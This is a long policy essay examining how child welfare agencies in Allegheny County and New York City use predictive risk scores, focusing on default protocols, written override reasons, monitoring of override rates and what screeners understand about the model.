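A default can also bring important history to light. Vaithianathan and colleagues matched old referrals to records from the local children's hospital. The odds of a later hospital visit related to suicide were 1.71 times as high after a referral that met the high-risk definition as after one that didn't. The ratio was 2.23 for non-Black children and 1.30 for Black children, so the flag predicted these visits noticeably less well for Black children. Still, a truant 14-year-old with a score of 19 may be in more danger than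 the school's call suggests.

That doesn't mean she needs an investigation. After looking at teenagers like her, the department concluded that it should consider steering them out of the child welfare system and towards other support. The default response may have been wrong in these cases, even if the score correctly identified the family.

Little evidence so far supports the hope that defaults would make decisions more consistent. The county's evaluation of the first version looked at 11 screeners who had handled many referrals both before and after the launch, and found no sign that any had become more consistent. With so few screeners, it could have detected only a very large change.

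The main argument against a default is that it requires supervisors to justify only one of two choices. A supervisor can accept the high-risk protocol without explanation but must write a justification to close the referral, and the county has said that it reviews overrides. When a supervisor is torn, that difference may decide the matter, though it has nothing to do with the family. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, citing Kawakami and colleagues, acknowledges that some screeners were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. The office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day, so even a few minutes matter.

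Under this default, the supervisor keeps the authority to decide but has to answer personally only for stopping an investigation, since anyone who lets one go ahead can say that the protocol called for it. Supervisors overrode about two in five defaults in the first two years, so this burden was evidently bearable, but it fell on those who used the judgment that the policy was meant to protect.

Team discussion can also help make sure that staff notice a family's history. In the two unnamed county agencies that Farley and colleagues studied, supervisors opened the score during a team meeting. The team compared it with their long discussion of the referral and the family's past, then made a group decision, which might differ from the score. The researchers watched the tool in use seven times and read 21 practice documents. They took their first findings to 11 focus groups, with 39 participants,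 to see whether workers, managers and the tools' developers recognised them.

Staff there valued the score but found it awkward to use in a group discussion, and said it sometimes fitted poorly with the content of the referral or with what the law required. When the score is advisory, a team can disregard it if it fits poorly. Allegheny's staff may close a referral because the allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of maltreatment, but if the score is 18 and a ten-year-old is in the house, the supervisor has to override the software to do it.

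## Written reasons for going against the score

Supervisors in Allegheny County must type out their reasons in their own words when they close a referral under the high-risk protocol, but not when they let the investigation go ahead.

Supervisors seem to need a written reason for overriding the high-risk protocol to stop an investigation, but not for overriding the low-risk protocol to start one. In the table of rules that Vaithianathan and colleagues published with the second version of the tool, "override documentation required" appears only beside the high-risk protocol. Under those rules, a supervisor who closes the referral of the truant 14-year-old with a score of 19 has to explain the decision in writing, but one who sends an investigator to the filthy house with a score of 5 does not.

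### What the written reason is for

The requirement to give written reasons is nearly as old as the tool. In 2017 the developers wrote that supervisors could override the mandatory flag at their discretion and that "all overrides are documented and reviewed". Two years later, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the default and the written justification together as a "nudge". In behavioural economics, a nudge steers people towards one option while leaving the others easy to take, though having to write a justification makes overriding the flag slightly harder.

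According to Kawakami and colleagues, the designers intended the text box to slow supervisors down and make them reflect before closing a high-scoring referral. They also intended it partly to collect feedback on scores that might be wrong. The department separately mentions a function for reporting scores that seem "wrong/surprising", which it describes as a quality check.

It is hard to use the same written reasons both to review supervisors' decisions and to collect their feedback on the model. One screener, C7, described a high score that seemed to come mainly from the records of a child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff went against the score. Suppose a supervisor had typed this into the override box. Someone reviewing supervisors would read the note to judge whether closing the case was justified, while someone checking the model would read it to judge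 whether the software should have counted the father at all, and would have to consider whether the score was misleading.

The county needed this second kind of reader. The department reported in 2019 that the tool's initial design called for about 1,000 variables, which made it hard to find every calculation error, and that analysts had to spot changes in the incoming data manually. Soon after the launch, a few screeners questioned scores for referrals that listed the same person under duplicate identification numbers, and the county corrected the problem in November 2016. But such concerns didn't necessarily reach anyone who could fix the software. When consultants at Hornby Zeller asked 18 screeners in early 2017 what they did about a score that looked inaccurate, nine said they told a supervisor and only one mentioned contacting the technology staff.

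### How staff found the feedback channel

By July 2021, the staff Kawakami and colleagues interviewed found the override process tedious and saw little value in it. One supervisor usually got no sign that anyone had read the explanations, and felt writing these "narratives" was a waste of time. Another participant said "there's no point" in giving feedback on the tool.

Some staff got replies to their feedback, but both screeners and supervisors described replies they found unhelpful, dismissive or even hostile. One worker said that giving feedback tended to result in "just explaining to you why the score is actually right", and some staff gave up on giving it. Staff also said they discussed the tool's behaviour critically with each other less often than before, and believed they were now less likely to disagree with it.

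The paper gives no counts, so it's hard to know how common these experiences were. It also doesn't quote any of the replies, and the analysts who wrote them may have had a point. The score predicts removal within two years, so if a supervisor writes that nothing in the call sounded dangerous, an analyst can correctly answer that the prediction still stands. But that answer doesn't help the supervisor much in deciding whether to send someone to the house this week.

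In its review of research on the tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) acknowledges that screeners "felt that their feedback on the AFST was discounted". It puts this under the heading of how screeners think the tool is being used, in a paper that contrasts perceived effects with actual ones. Whether a reply was dismissive is partly a matter of perception, but the department could check whether screeners received any reply at all.

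The department's better defence is that it changed the tool in response to staff. One of the screeners' main requests was for the current allegation to count towards the score. The department had left it out because it thought screeners could assess the allegation themselves, but it "yielded" and added the type of allegation to the second version because this increased their confidence in the score. Yet more than two years later, some staff didn't know about the change. C7 told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then reran a referral with new allegations of neglect and substance abuse and watched the score go up. Others were unsure or thought that allegations made little difference.

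The evidence that people avoid overrides to save work is weaker. Kawakami and colleagues say only that wanting to save work "may sometimes" influence decisions to follow the high-risk protocol. In their detailed accounts, supervisors investigate against their own judgment because of pressure from managers, which would exist even if an override took one click.

### Does giving a reason make a decision more one's own?

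The case for thinking so can be set out in four steps:

1. To write a reason, a supervisor has to work out what it is about this family that makes an investigation unnecessary.
2. A supervisor who has worked that out is more likely to be acting on their own judgment, and to agree with the outcome.
3. The written reason also gives them an answer if somebody later questions the decision.
4. A decision is more fully a worker's own if it depends on their judgment and they agree with it and can answer for it.

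The last step follows from what ownership means here. The others depend on how people behave.

Staff clearly work out reasons for going against the score, but they seem to do it without the text box. Kawakami and colleagues watched a screener notice that a parent had a criminal record but had stayed out of trouble for ten years. The screener saw other signs that the parent had "started a new life" and decided that the record didn't matter. Other screeners suspected that a run of calls came from parents reporting each other during a dispute. Both screeners and supervisors said that they went against scores mainly because of the details of the allegation. If so, supervisors who override the protocol usually have a reason before they write one down.

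Writing down the reason could still improve it. Most people have found a hole in an argument only when they tried to put it on paper. The staff didn't think the process helped them, but they may be wrong, just as C1 was wrong about never changing a recommendation because of the score. Comparing how well closures held up after overrides with and without a written reason would help settle this.

A written reason may protect a supervisor who has to answer for closing a referral that later goes badly. But the caseworkers who complained to S2 were complaining about referrals S2 had sent for investigation, and the county requires no written reason for following the protocol on those. The reasons it does collect are for referrals that caseworkers never see. S2 and three screeners wished the tool would help them justify decisions to the people affected.

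### Does a one-sided duty push people to follow the score?

The opposing argument starts from the cost of writing:

1. Overriding the high-risk protocol takes more work than following it, and someone reviews the result.
2. Supervisors have little time for each referral, and some referrals are close calls.
3. In some close calls, the extra work is enough to make a supervisor choose the investigation.
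4. Those decisions then depend on the cost of disagreeing and not on the supervisor's view of the family.
5. Because staff have to defend only one of the choices, they also come to see it as a deviation, even though the policy allows both.

The county's own rules establish that overriding the score takes more work than following it. There is also good evidence that time is short, since the supervisors whom researchers watched took about six minutes per decision. If writing a reason took three minutes (an invented figure), an override would take 50% longer than an ordinary decision. C9, a screener, reported usually following the score more "if you're in a hurry". Screeners don't write the override reasons, so this doesn't show that having to write them deters anyone, but it does suggest that time pressure makes people rely more on the score.

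Nobody has shown how often the extra work of writing a reason changes the decision in a close case. Without the requirement, the override rate in the tool's first two years might have been 40% or 55% instead of 39%. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found a later rise in investigations under the high-risk protocol. That fits the staff's belief that they now disagree with the score less, but the rise coincided with other policy changes.

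The claim that staff come to see overriding as a deviation rests mostly on what they said about the replies. One worker complained that "we are told why we're wrong". Someone who expects that response is likely to write defensively or not at all. But the harm here comes from the replies. If analysts had thanked supervisors for spotting the jailed father and explained what had been changed, the same text box might have made staff feel like experts the county was consulting.

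Both arguments could be right, because they are largely about different referrals. Writing a reason may give supervisors more control over the decisions where they override the score, but the prospect of having to write one may also lead them to accept some scores they would otherwise have overridden.

The argument for giving reasons also doesn't justify asking for them only when a supervisor closes a high-scoring referral. If working out why a family doesn't need an investigation makes that decision more the supervisor's own, working out why a family does need one should have the same effect. Defending the one-sided rule requires the further premise that wrongly closing a high-scoring referral is so much worse than wrongly investigating one that only the closure deserves a second look.

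Supervisors do not have to give written reasons for investigating a high-risk referral. Many people would accept that, since a missed case can end in a child's death. But the Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists reducing "intrusive investigations where there is low likelihood that maltreatment exists" among the tool's main purposes. When Vaithianathan and colleagues tested the model on past investigations, fewer than half of the referrals that met the high-risk definition led to a child's removal within two years. Some of the other families will have needed help, and an investigation may have got it to them, but for others it will have been an intrusion.

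### Requiring reasons for both choices

Suppose the county required a written reason for every decision under the high-risk protocol. The cost can be roughly estimated from figures published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. In 2017 the hotline received 11,751 general protective services referrals. The developers expected about 24% of referrals to carry the high-risk flag, and supervisors closed 39% of those that did:

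11,751 × 0.24 ≈ 2,820 flagged referrals

2,820 × 0.39 ≈ 1,100 written reasons under the present rule

2,820 − 1,100 ≈ 1,720 additional reasons under a two-sided rule

That adds slightly fewer than five a day across the whole office. At three minutes each, they take about 86 hours a year.

If having to write a reason had discouraged supervisors from overriding, overrides should become more common after the change, when both choices take the same effort. If the rate stayed the same, pressure from managers or real agreement with the score would better explain why supervisors follow the protocol.

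The effect would depend largely on which reasons the county accepted. If supervisors could simply write "The score was high," following the protocol would again be the easy choice. The county could require a reason that concerns the family and doesn't mention the score. Supervisors could then pass that reason on to the caseworker without revealing the score, which would have helped S2. A caseworker might guess that the score was behind a weak reason, but the supervisor would at least have had to notice that the reason was weak.

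Written reasons would also help distinguish supervisors who followed the protocol because they were worried about the family from those who deferred to the software. They would do so imperfectly, because families with high scores tend to have long histories, and a supervisor who has already decided to follow the protocol can probably find something in the file to justify it.

A reason written before anyone sees the score would be better evidence. Allegheny's screeners already do something similar when they rate each referral for risk and safety before running the tool. They must do this whether the score turns out high or low. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, an early study of the AFST found that screeners' decisions matched these ratings more closely than they matched the score. But a rating from 1 to 3 includes no reasons, and the screener gives it, while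 a supervisor makes the final decision.

None of this would help much if nobody responded to the explanations. Supervisors who resent writing 1,100 unread narratives a year won't want to write 2,820. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that developers could train the model on patterns in many workers' overrides, and that agencies could give staff balanced feedback on their decisions, including the outcomes. A supervisor who closed a referral like the one with the jailed father would then find out whether anyone called about that child again.

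## Supervisory review and the monitoring of override rates

In Allegheny County, a supervisor reviews each screener's recommendation before it becomes a decision. Managers also track how often staff depart from the high-risk protocol. A supervisor reviewing one family's case can ask what the caller said and whether the records support it, but the monthly override rate shows only how often staff and software disagreed.

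### Checking a single referral

A supervisor who thinks a write-up has too little information can send it back and have the screener gather more, for example by phoning the caller again. Under this kind of review, the screener can't make the final decision but can change the outcome by making a good case. The screener also doesn't have to answer for the decision alone.

Screeners are more likely to agree with a supervisor's decision if they know the reason for it. C9, a screener interviewed by Kawakami and colleagues, recalled being surprised by some of the supervisors' decisions before the AFST, and thought decisions had become a little more consistent since. Another screener guessed that supervisors who rejected a screener's recommendation and sided with the score might be trying to "align with directives from administration". A screener who believes this won't see the supervisor's decision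 as a second opinion about the family.

Staff also consult each other informally, although the county officially assigns one screener and one supervisor to each referral. Supervisor S1 said "it's not like we all work in a little bubble", and described brief discussions about cases such as a score of 19 that nothing in the allegations seemed to explain. Such a conversation can reassure a supervisor that closing the referral is reasonable, but one supervisor still has to enter the override.

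### Monthly meetings about overrides

Some staff had attended monthly meetings where an internal analytics team discussed how often they overrode the high-risk protocol. Others had only heard about them. They didn't know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but they sensed that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken limit. One supervisor said that "someone's watching" to make sure staff assigned "the majority of those high risk protocols" for investigation.

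One worker, apparently a supervisor, described a referral in which the family's history produces a high score, but the allegation is minor and nothing suggests that the children are unsafe. The screener asks, "Do I have to assign this?" The worker talks it through with the screener, "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some screeners and supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes went along with a score against their best judgment.

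All of this is perceived pressure, reported by several people in a sample of 13. Kawakami and colleagues do not describe any manager setting a limit on overrides, or the county disciplining anyone for overriding too often. The perception still matters for ownership, because a supervisor who expects to be accused may change a decision to avoid it, even if no manager would have accused them.

The feared accusation of not using the tool is oddly worded, because a supervisor who reads a score, weighs it against the allegation and rejects it has used the tool exactly as the county's policy describes. If staff believe that managers count only agreement with the score as use, they can prove they considered the score only by following it.

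### The county's reasons and its reply

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gave a more innocent reason for monitoring in 2019, when it said that child welfare leaders had reviewed monthly quality assurance reports since the tool's launch "to monitor the performance of the AFST". It didn't say whether these reports include override rates, so they may not be connected to the meetings that staff described.

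Counting overrides is useful even if nobody intends to discipline staff. A sudden rise could mean that a data feed has broken or that callers are reporting different kinds of problems. The department also lists making screeners' use of data more consistent as one of the tool's three main aims, and it can hardly judge that without comparing how staff respond to similar scores.

Managers can't tell from an override rate whether the tool or the supervisors are wrong. If supervisors close 40% of flagged referrals, the threshold may be too low, or the supervisors may be too reluctant to investigate. Managers who want to learn about the tool have to take seriously the possibility that the threshold is too low, but staff who had received replies defending the score had reason to doubt that managers would.

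In its 2024 review of research, the department acknowledges that some screeners felt pressure to follow the score. It also cites an early study in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory flags. That rate is a poor measure of the pressure that staff reported in 2021, because a supervisor may close a quarter of flagged referrals and still be nervous about closing the next one.

When the department acknowledges the pressure, it doesn't say whether managers expect a particular override rate. Telling staff the expected rate would at least let them argue about it, and if there isn't one, saying so might remove much of the worry.

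Research on managers elsewhere suggests why staff and managers might see the same meeting so differently. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2023), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues interviewed 16 people at three unnamed agencies, mostly leaders and the staff who develop or evaluate AI tools. Leaders and developers who favoured the tools spoke of "convincing" frontline workers of their value, and the reasons they gave for workers' doubts didn't always match the workers' own. A manager who sees disagreement as a failure of persuasion will tend to see a falling override rate as progress. Only two participants were frontline workers, and agency contacts chose whom the researchers met, so the study is better evidence of how managers think than of what workers want.

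### How much a monthly rate varies by chance

Some of the movement in an override rate is chance. The earlier estimate of 2,820 flagged referrals a year comes to about 235 a month. Suppose supervisors have a steady 39% chance of closing each one, and that the decisions are independent of each other. The standard deviation of the monthly rate, which measures its typical distance from the average, is then:

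√(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 235) ≈ 0.032, or about 3 percentage points

If nobody changed how they made decisions, the office's rate would still fall anywhere between 33% and 45% in about 19 months out of 20. For a single supervisor with 40 flagged referrals a month (an invented figure), the range would be much wider, from about 24% to 54%. Staff who felt they had crossed a line "in some months" may therefore have been hearing about ordinary variation. The rate could also have moved because the families reported or the supervisors on duty had changed.

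A perceived limit on overrides also makes one family's outcome depend on other families. A supervisor might believe that managers will tolerate 16 closures out of 40 flagged referrals, and have closed 16 by the 25th of the month. If a school then reported a truant 14-year-old with a score of 19 and no sign of danger at home, the supervisor would send an investigator, though they would have closed the same referral on the 3rd. They would still have the authority to close it and would think it should be closed, but their view of the girl would not affect the decision.

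Kawakami and colleagues recommend that agencies design measures of decision quality with the workers whose decisions will be measured. An office might count closed referrals that led to a serious new allegation, and investigations that found nothing requiring action. Both numbers would take months to collect, and neither would be a perfect test of a decision. But unlike a concurrence rate, which anyone can improve by accepting the default, these numbers would improve only if a supervisor judged families better.

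Risk scores can also make performance measures fairer. New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) accounts for risk when it assesses the organisations that provide services to families. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), a model estimates each family's risk at the start of the service, and ACS groups programmes by the average risk of the families they served. This presumably stops a programme with many high-risk families from looking worse than one with easier cases. Because the score is used to measure how difficult the work was, staff don't have to agree with it for their programme to get a good result.

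### Between managers and caseworkers

Allegheny's supervisors also hear from the caseworkers who carry out the investigations. One supervisor, S2, had gone against their own judgment in sending some families for investigation. S2 had to answer to both managers, who might object to a closure, and caseworkers, who might object to an investigation.

Having to answer for a decision usually makes people take more ownership of it if they can give their real reasons. S2 could tell managers why a family didn't need a visit, but could not easily tell a caseworker that a visit was going ahead because of a risk score. The caseworker receives what looks like a considered judgment that the family needs investigating, even when the supervisor who approved the visit disagreed.

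If a supervisor told the caseworker that a protocol required the investigation, the caseworker would learn most of what the county withholds from caseworkers. As long as supervisors follow scores they disagree with, the county can't both fully protect the family from stigma and let the supervisor be candid with the caseworker.

Concern for caseworkers can affect other referrals too. While the researchers watched, one supervisor, S2, closed a referral with a score of 13, which triggers no default, reasoning that caseworkers shouldn't have to take it on. If supervisors investigate some families because managers are watching, but close less closely watched referrals to protect caseworkers' time, some investigations may go to the wrong families. This single decision can't show how often that happens.

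Some screeners expected much heavier workloads if everyone obeyed the score. C5 thought the county would need "at least 50% more" caseworkers. The county's 2017 figures suggest a smaller increase, if C5 meant the high-risk protocol alone. Supervisors were closing an estimated 1,100 flagged referrals a year. At the screening rate of the time, they were sending roughly 4,900 other general protective services referrals, including flagged ones they didn't override, for investigation. If the law required an investigation of the remaining 4,000 or so reports, then:

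1,100 ÷ (4,900 + 4,000) ≈ 12% more investigations

C5 may have been thinking of every score labelled "high", which would add many more. Even 12% is a lot for an already stretched office, and caseworkers would have to do that work on families supervisors had judged not to need it.

### Deciding as a team in Colorado

Although Douglas County's score is advisory, managers could still compare each team's decisions with the scores it saw. The whole team would share responsibility for any disagreement with the score, so no single supervisor would have to explain it.

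Caseworkers, who do the investigations, sit on these teams, so they can hear why a referral needs investigating and object before the team decides. That should make agreement easier. If a colleague later asks why the county is visiting a family, a team member can recount the discussion, whereas S2 had only a score and couldn't mention it.

When the team holds the authority, each caseworker gives up some of their own and may have to accept a decision they would not have made alone. Each person also has less influence, although the team as a whole keeps a great deal, since Eiermann and colleagues found that teams were unlikely to change their decisions to match the score. Accountability also becomes weaker, or at least more comfortable. If a closed referral goes badly, several people share the decision, and each can think that the others would have spoken up if it had been wrong.

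A team can also put pressure on its members. A new caseworker who is worried by a score of 19 may keep quiet after a respected colleague dismisses it, and the unspoken objection won't appear in the transcripts. So a team may protect its members from a manager's count of overrides but still leave some of them feeling that the decision wasn't theirs.

Team decisions also take time from more people. At Douglas County's pace of about five referrals per meeting, Allegheny would need at least 16 meetings a day to discuss every referral. It could instead limit team meetings to referrals where the supervisor wants to override the high-risk protocol. At 1,100 a year, that would be about three a day, fewer than one Douglas County meeting covers.

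### Extra review in New York City

ACS uses a score after an investigation has begun. Its Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol tool, in use since May 2018, ranks open investigations by the likelihood that a child will be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. The model makes this prediction on about the tenth day, and each investigation takes the score of its highest-risk child. A quality assurance unit then reviews the cases at the top of the list. The unit can review about 3,000 of the city's roughly 50,000 investigations a year, or 6%.

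The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation reports that the city's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) doesn't share scores with the quality assurance staff who review a case or the staff who investigate it. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) adds that ACS doesn't tell caseworkers, families or families' lawyers when the algorithm flags a case. The analysts who run the model are therefore the most likely people to see scores, though the city's report doesn't identify who has access.

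Reviewers may still be able to tell roughly where a case ranked. The model produces a ranked list, and the city doesn't say whether reviewers receive the cases in order. Even if they don't, anyone who knows how the unit selects cases can infer that a case assigned to them ranked near the top. An investigator who gets a call from the unit could infer the same, since the city publishes a description of the process every year.

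The city's description of the feedback investigators receive makes the review sound fairly modest. If reviewers find "gaps in routine, required documentation or practice", they speak to the field office and later check that it has dealt with them. The Markup describes a more forceful process, in which a senior specialist may hold an "action meeting" with the investigators and direct them to take steps they might otherwise have skipped. An ACS spokesperson, Marisa Kaufman, confirmed that these steps can include interviews with relatives and other contacts. In some cases they include service referrals or consultations with clinical experts and the agency's family court lawyers.

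The city also says that the tool plays no part in decisions about services or interventions beyond choosing cases for review. That is compatible with Kaufman's account, because specialists decide what to ask for. But a family might get a service referral only because its score led to a review, so the score can greatly affect the family even if the people making the decision never see it.

This arrangement gives the investigator less authority, because a specialist can direct the next steps, and more answerability, because someone outside the team checks the work. The investigator's influence depends on how much the specialist listens. Agreement is more likely than in S2's position, because the investigator hears a specific criticism, such as a missing interview with a grandmother, and can accept it or explain why the interview wasn't needed. Because ACS never shows the investigator the score,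 nobody can accuse them of ignoring it, but they also can't point out when it rests on a mistake in the records.

Reviewers who assume a child is in danger because the model selected the case will usually be wrong. Severe harm is rare, and an internal ACS audit obtained by The Markup found that predictions about hundreds of cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct". The audit also found that the model identified past cases of severe harm more accurately than the criteria ACS had used before, such as having a child under one or a caretaker who abused drugs or alcohol. Hiding the score may stop reviewers from giving a 19 more weight than a 17, but they also need to know that most of the families they review will never have a case of severe harm.

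ACS may withhold scores for only some of its tools. The agency now reports six, including one introduced in February 2025 that estimates the risk of further maltreatment in families who have received preventive services for about 100 days. Senior staff use its predictions to decide which planning conferences a specialist should attend. The city says it gives specialists and service providers "consistent, actionable information", but doesn't say whether this includes the score. Defector's critical article *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing Summarizes The Last 30* (2026) says the city's disclosures don't explain exactly how caseworkers use the algorithms. The complaint is fair for this newer tool, but less so for the one that selects investigations, because the city states clearly that investigators don't get the score.

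ACS told The Markup that it had not studied how the extra review affects case outcomes and that designing an experiment to do so wasn't feasible. ACS could still make a useful comparison without withholding reviews from the highest-risk families. The unit can review only a limited number of cases, so some investigations narrowly miss selection. ACS could compare later harm and removals in these cases with those in cases that were narrowly selected, and ask investigators in both groups whether they had felt able to make their own decisions.

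## What workers know about the score and the question it answers

Allegheny's screeners and supervisors see the score, unlike New York's investigators, but the county has told them little about where it comes from. The public can learn far more from Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019), which makes eight documents available, including the developers' account of their method, an ethics review and the evaluations.

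According to Kawakami and colleagues, the tool's designers and administrators deliberately limited what staff knew about its inputs. They worried that staff who knew too much would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted, as caseworkers elsewhere have done with tools they fill in themselves. Staff remembered some training, years earlier, in how to run and read the score, but few remembered being told what data went in or how much each item counted. One screener, C3, asked the visiting researcher how the tool worked. Another, C7, compared using it to "religious faith".

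Staff had access to more information about the score than this secrecy suggests. The researchers checked staff's beliefs against the county's published documents, which screeners could also have read. Decision-makers can also look up the data behind the screening score in Client View, the program they use to search county records, according to *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project* (Veale, 2019), a draft review of a separate plan to offer voluntary services to new mothers. The main thing staff lacked was an explanation of how the software turns those records into a number.

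Veale also argues that people form "folk theories" of a system whether or not they know how it works, so secrecy does little to prevent them. He was writing about families and stigma, but his point also holds for the hotline staff.

### Guessing games and reruns

C7 recalled screeners who would "gamble on what this score's gonna be" before running it. C3 described researching a family, noticing how much history it had, and betting on a number. The guesses were often accurate, so staff had learned something about the tool. Their accuracy may also mean that the score often added little to what staff had already worked out.

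Screeners and supervisors also ran small experiments. To see how much a father's records mattered, a worker could run the score without him and then with him. If the score rose from 12 to 16 (invented numbers), his records had moved the family up four bands.

If adding the father changed the score, the worker still wouldn't know why, because that changes the number of parents on the referral and also brings in his jail record and any past referrals. The software sorts probabilities into 20 bands, so a change too small to cross a boundary leaves the score the same and looks like no effect. Staff couldn't vary much else, because the software reads saved records and altering those would make the file inaccurate.

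These reruns weaken the county's reason for telling staff so little. Someone can raise a score without knowing the model's 126 weights, just by adding a certain kind of relative, and staff had found that out for themselves. C2 described a mother with no child welfare history whose referral became an automatic screen-in once someone added the father, who had children with other people the county knew well. So the restriction mainly withheld what staff needed to judge when a score deserved attention. Kawakami and colleagues say it is unclear whether the restriction achieved its purpose. The closest thing to manipulation they describe is a worker who held back when entering allegation types, trying to keep the score fair.

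### What staff got right and wrong

When the researchers visited in July 2021, the second version of the model had been in use for more than two and a half years. Staff's beliefs about it compare with the published weights as follows:

| What staff believed | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Repeated past referrals raise the score | They do |
| Younger alleged victims raise it | They do: infants, toddlers and preschool children count for more than teenagers |
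| More people on the referral raise it | More parents, alleged perpetrators or victims raise it, but more children lower it |
| Mental health and drug records raise it | Substance abuse raises it slightly; neurotic disorders, a group that includes anxiety, lower it slightly |
| Public benefits raise it | Not since November 2018 |

The mistake about children is understandable. A negative weight means that an extra child lowers the score if everything else stays the same, but other factors usually change too. C3 worried about a niece, "really a good mother", who has three children by three fathers. Each child brings in another father and his records. An extra child who is an alleged victim also adds to the number of victims, which raises the score.

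The screen also shows only the highest score in the household. Suppose a ten-year-old scores 15, and then a baby is born who scores 17. The larger family lowers the ten-year-old's score to 14, but the screener now sees 17. Someone who has noticed that big families tend to get high scores may be right about the scores on the screen, and mistaken only about the weight the model gives family size.

The mistake about public benefits could do more harm. S1, a supervisor, said public assistance was one of the things driving a family's score. That was true of the first version, which the county has retired, but Vaithianathan and colleagues list welfare payments and food assistance among the records that the second version dropped. A supervisor who discounts a high score because the family gets food assistance is correcting for something the software no longer counts, and might close the case partly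 because of that mistake.

S1's broader suspicion, that the computer largely misses people who don't use public systems, is better supported. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that its mental health and drug treatment records cover publicly funded services, so a family that pays privately leaves fewer records for the software to use. Staff were unsure whether the model used race directly. The department says it left race out because including it didn't improve accuracy, but accepts that other predictors, such as criminal justice history, may be correlated with race.

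Some staff knew they were guessing at the reasons for a score. C6 said screeners could "constantly get into a place" of assuming that one factor must be behind it. C2 had learned that a long history doesn't always produce a high number. The law may partly explain this mismatch. According to the department, an unfounded report must leave the system after one year and 120 days, and the software can't use it after that. A screener who remembers the family's earlier calls could expect a higher score than the remaining records support.

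### The score that fell from 14 to 7

S2, the supervisor who felt bound by high scores, had run the tool several times on the same referral and seen the score change, once from 14 to 7, even though the inputs appeared to be the same.

The drop from 14 to 7 moved the family past about a third of all the children in the ranking, from between the 65th and 70th percentiles of predicted risk to between the 30th and 35th. It could also change the default, because under the rules since October 2019, if every child in a home is seven or older, the supervisor is free to choose at a score of 14, but the software selects closure at a score of 7.

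Kawakami and colleagues don't identify the cause. The department says scores change as the underlying data change and can miss records filed under a duplicate identification number. If someone had merged or split such records between runs, the score could have changed without S2 altering anything. A software fault could also have caused the change.

Episodes like this led S2, C1 and C7 to see the tool as over-sensitive or unreliable. That made the pressure to follow high scores worse for S2, who was expected to defer to a score that workers couldn't explain and had seen fall by half.

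### Removal within two years and danger today

Even a worker who could guess every score would need to know that the scores forecast removal within two years. The county has described this outcome in different ways. In 2019, the on-screen text called it the likelihood that the referral would result in the "need" for a protective removal. By October 2026, the county's web page about the tool described it as "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years".

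Those are three different things. Some harm to children never comes to light, and a child can enter care without anyone having harmed them, as in S2's example of a single mother who dies. A worker who relied on the web page could reasonably treat a score of 19 as a warning of abuse, though the developers trained the model on removals.

Screeners and supervisors are mostly trying to answer a more urgent question. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports design interviews from the same two office visits, in which five of them discussed it. All five agreed that the tool predicted a fundamentally different kind of risk from the one they assessed. C7 and S3 considered risk over days to months. C7 said screeners ask "will this child be harmed", not whether the child will be removed.

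The two questions can have different answers, in either direction. S1 said truancy doesn't put a 15- or 16-year-old at high risk, whatever the family's records contain. Staff screened in another referral despite its low score because of worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The software had no access to information about the visit.

Managers saw the disagreement differently. In 2018 a deputy director of the department told a journalist that screeners wanted to focus on the allegation, "not the child's future risk a year or two down the line", and that getting them to trust the score was "a process". But more trust wouldn't settle the disagreement, because a screener can believe a forecast is accurate and still think it isn't the hotline's job to act on it. Some staff objected for that reason.

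This also makes it harder to claim that the model is more accurate than the staff. Kawakami and colleagues point out that such comparisons may judge workers on a task they aren't doing. If a screener closes a referral because the child is safe this month, and a court removes the child 20 months later, the screener may still have been right even though the model correctly predicted the removal.

### The objection that the agency causes removals

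C6 had a deeper complaint. The county's own involvement was bound to raise the risk of removal, C6 argued, because nobody else can remove a child. The worry can be put as a loop:

1. A family has a long record with the county, so it gets a high score.
2. The high score leads to an investigation.
3. The investigation gives the county another chance to find grounds for removal.
4. If a removal follows, it appears to confirm the score, and later versions of the model may learn from it.

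The department replies that a judge decides on placements, with lawyers representing the parents, the children and the county, which makes the outcome "reasonably independent of the County child welfare system". This answers part of the objection, since a judge can refuse a removal the county wants. But judges rule only on the families who reach court, and the county's choices about whom to investigate affect which families do.

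Two features of the system weaken the loop. The developers fitted the second version only to children whose referrals the county had investigated, so the model estimates how likely a removal is once an investigation takes place. A family doesn't score higher simply because the county is more likely to investigate it. Caseworkers also can't see the score, so a score of 19 can't directly make them more suspicious. But the family history that helped produce the score can still make them suspicious.

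C6 also described the families caught in the loop. The ones C6 saw investigated at every referral were "tripping on every single crack", though staff had heard the tool described as a way to find families who "slip through the cracks".

Hospital records, which the agency doesn't create, provide better evidence for the designers. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that, under the first version, 0.65% of children with a placement score of 20 had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of those who scored 1. So the score tracks something beyond the county's own habits. It's still a poor guide to any one child, since more than 99 in 100 of the top scorers had no such visit. *Better Together?* found that children had fewer later hospitalisations when workers had access to a removal-risk score built from records they could already see. This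 suggests that a prediction of removal can help protect children even though it answers a different question.

### Why the same score can be useless or welcome

The designers knew that workers concentrate on the short term, and they chose a two-year outcome partly to encourage staff to weigh the longer term as well. Some staff liked the idea in principle but were confused about how to apply it, such as whether to recommend an investigation this week for a child who is safe now but has a high chance of removal within two years.

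A long-range forecast is a poor basis for choosing between an investigation and nothing, because an investigation responds to suspected maltreatment. But the county's web page now lists other responses that the score can inform, including services, referrals and "less intrusive supports". A high score on the truant teenager's referral is much easier to act on if the screener can recommend one of those.

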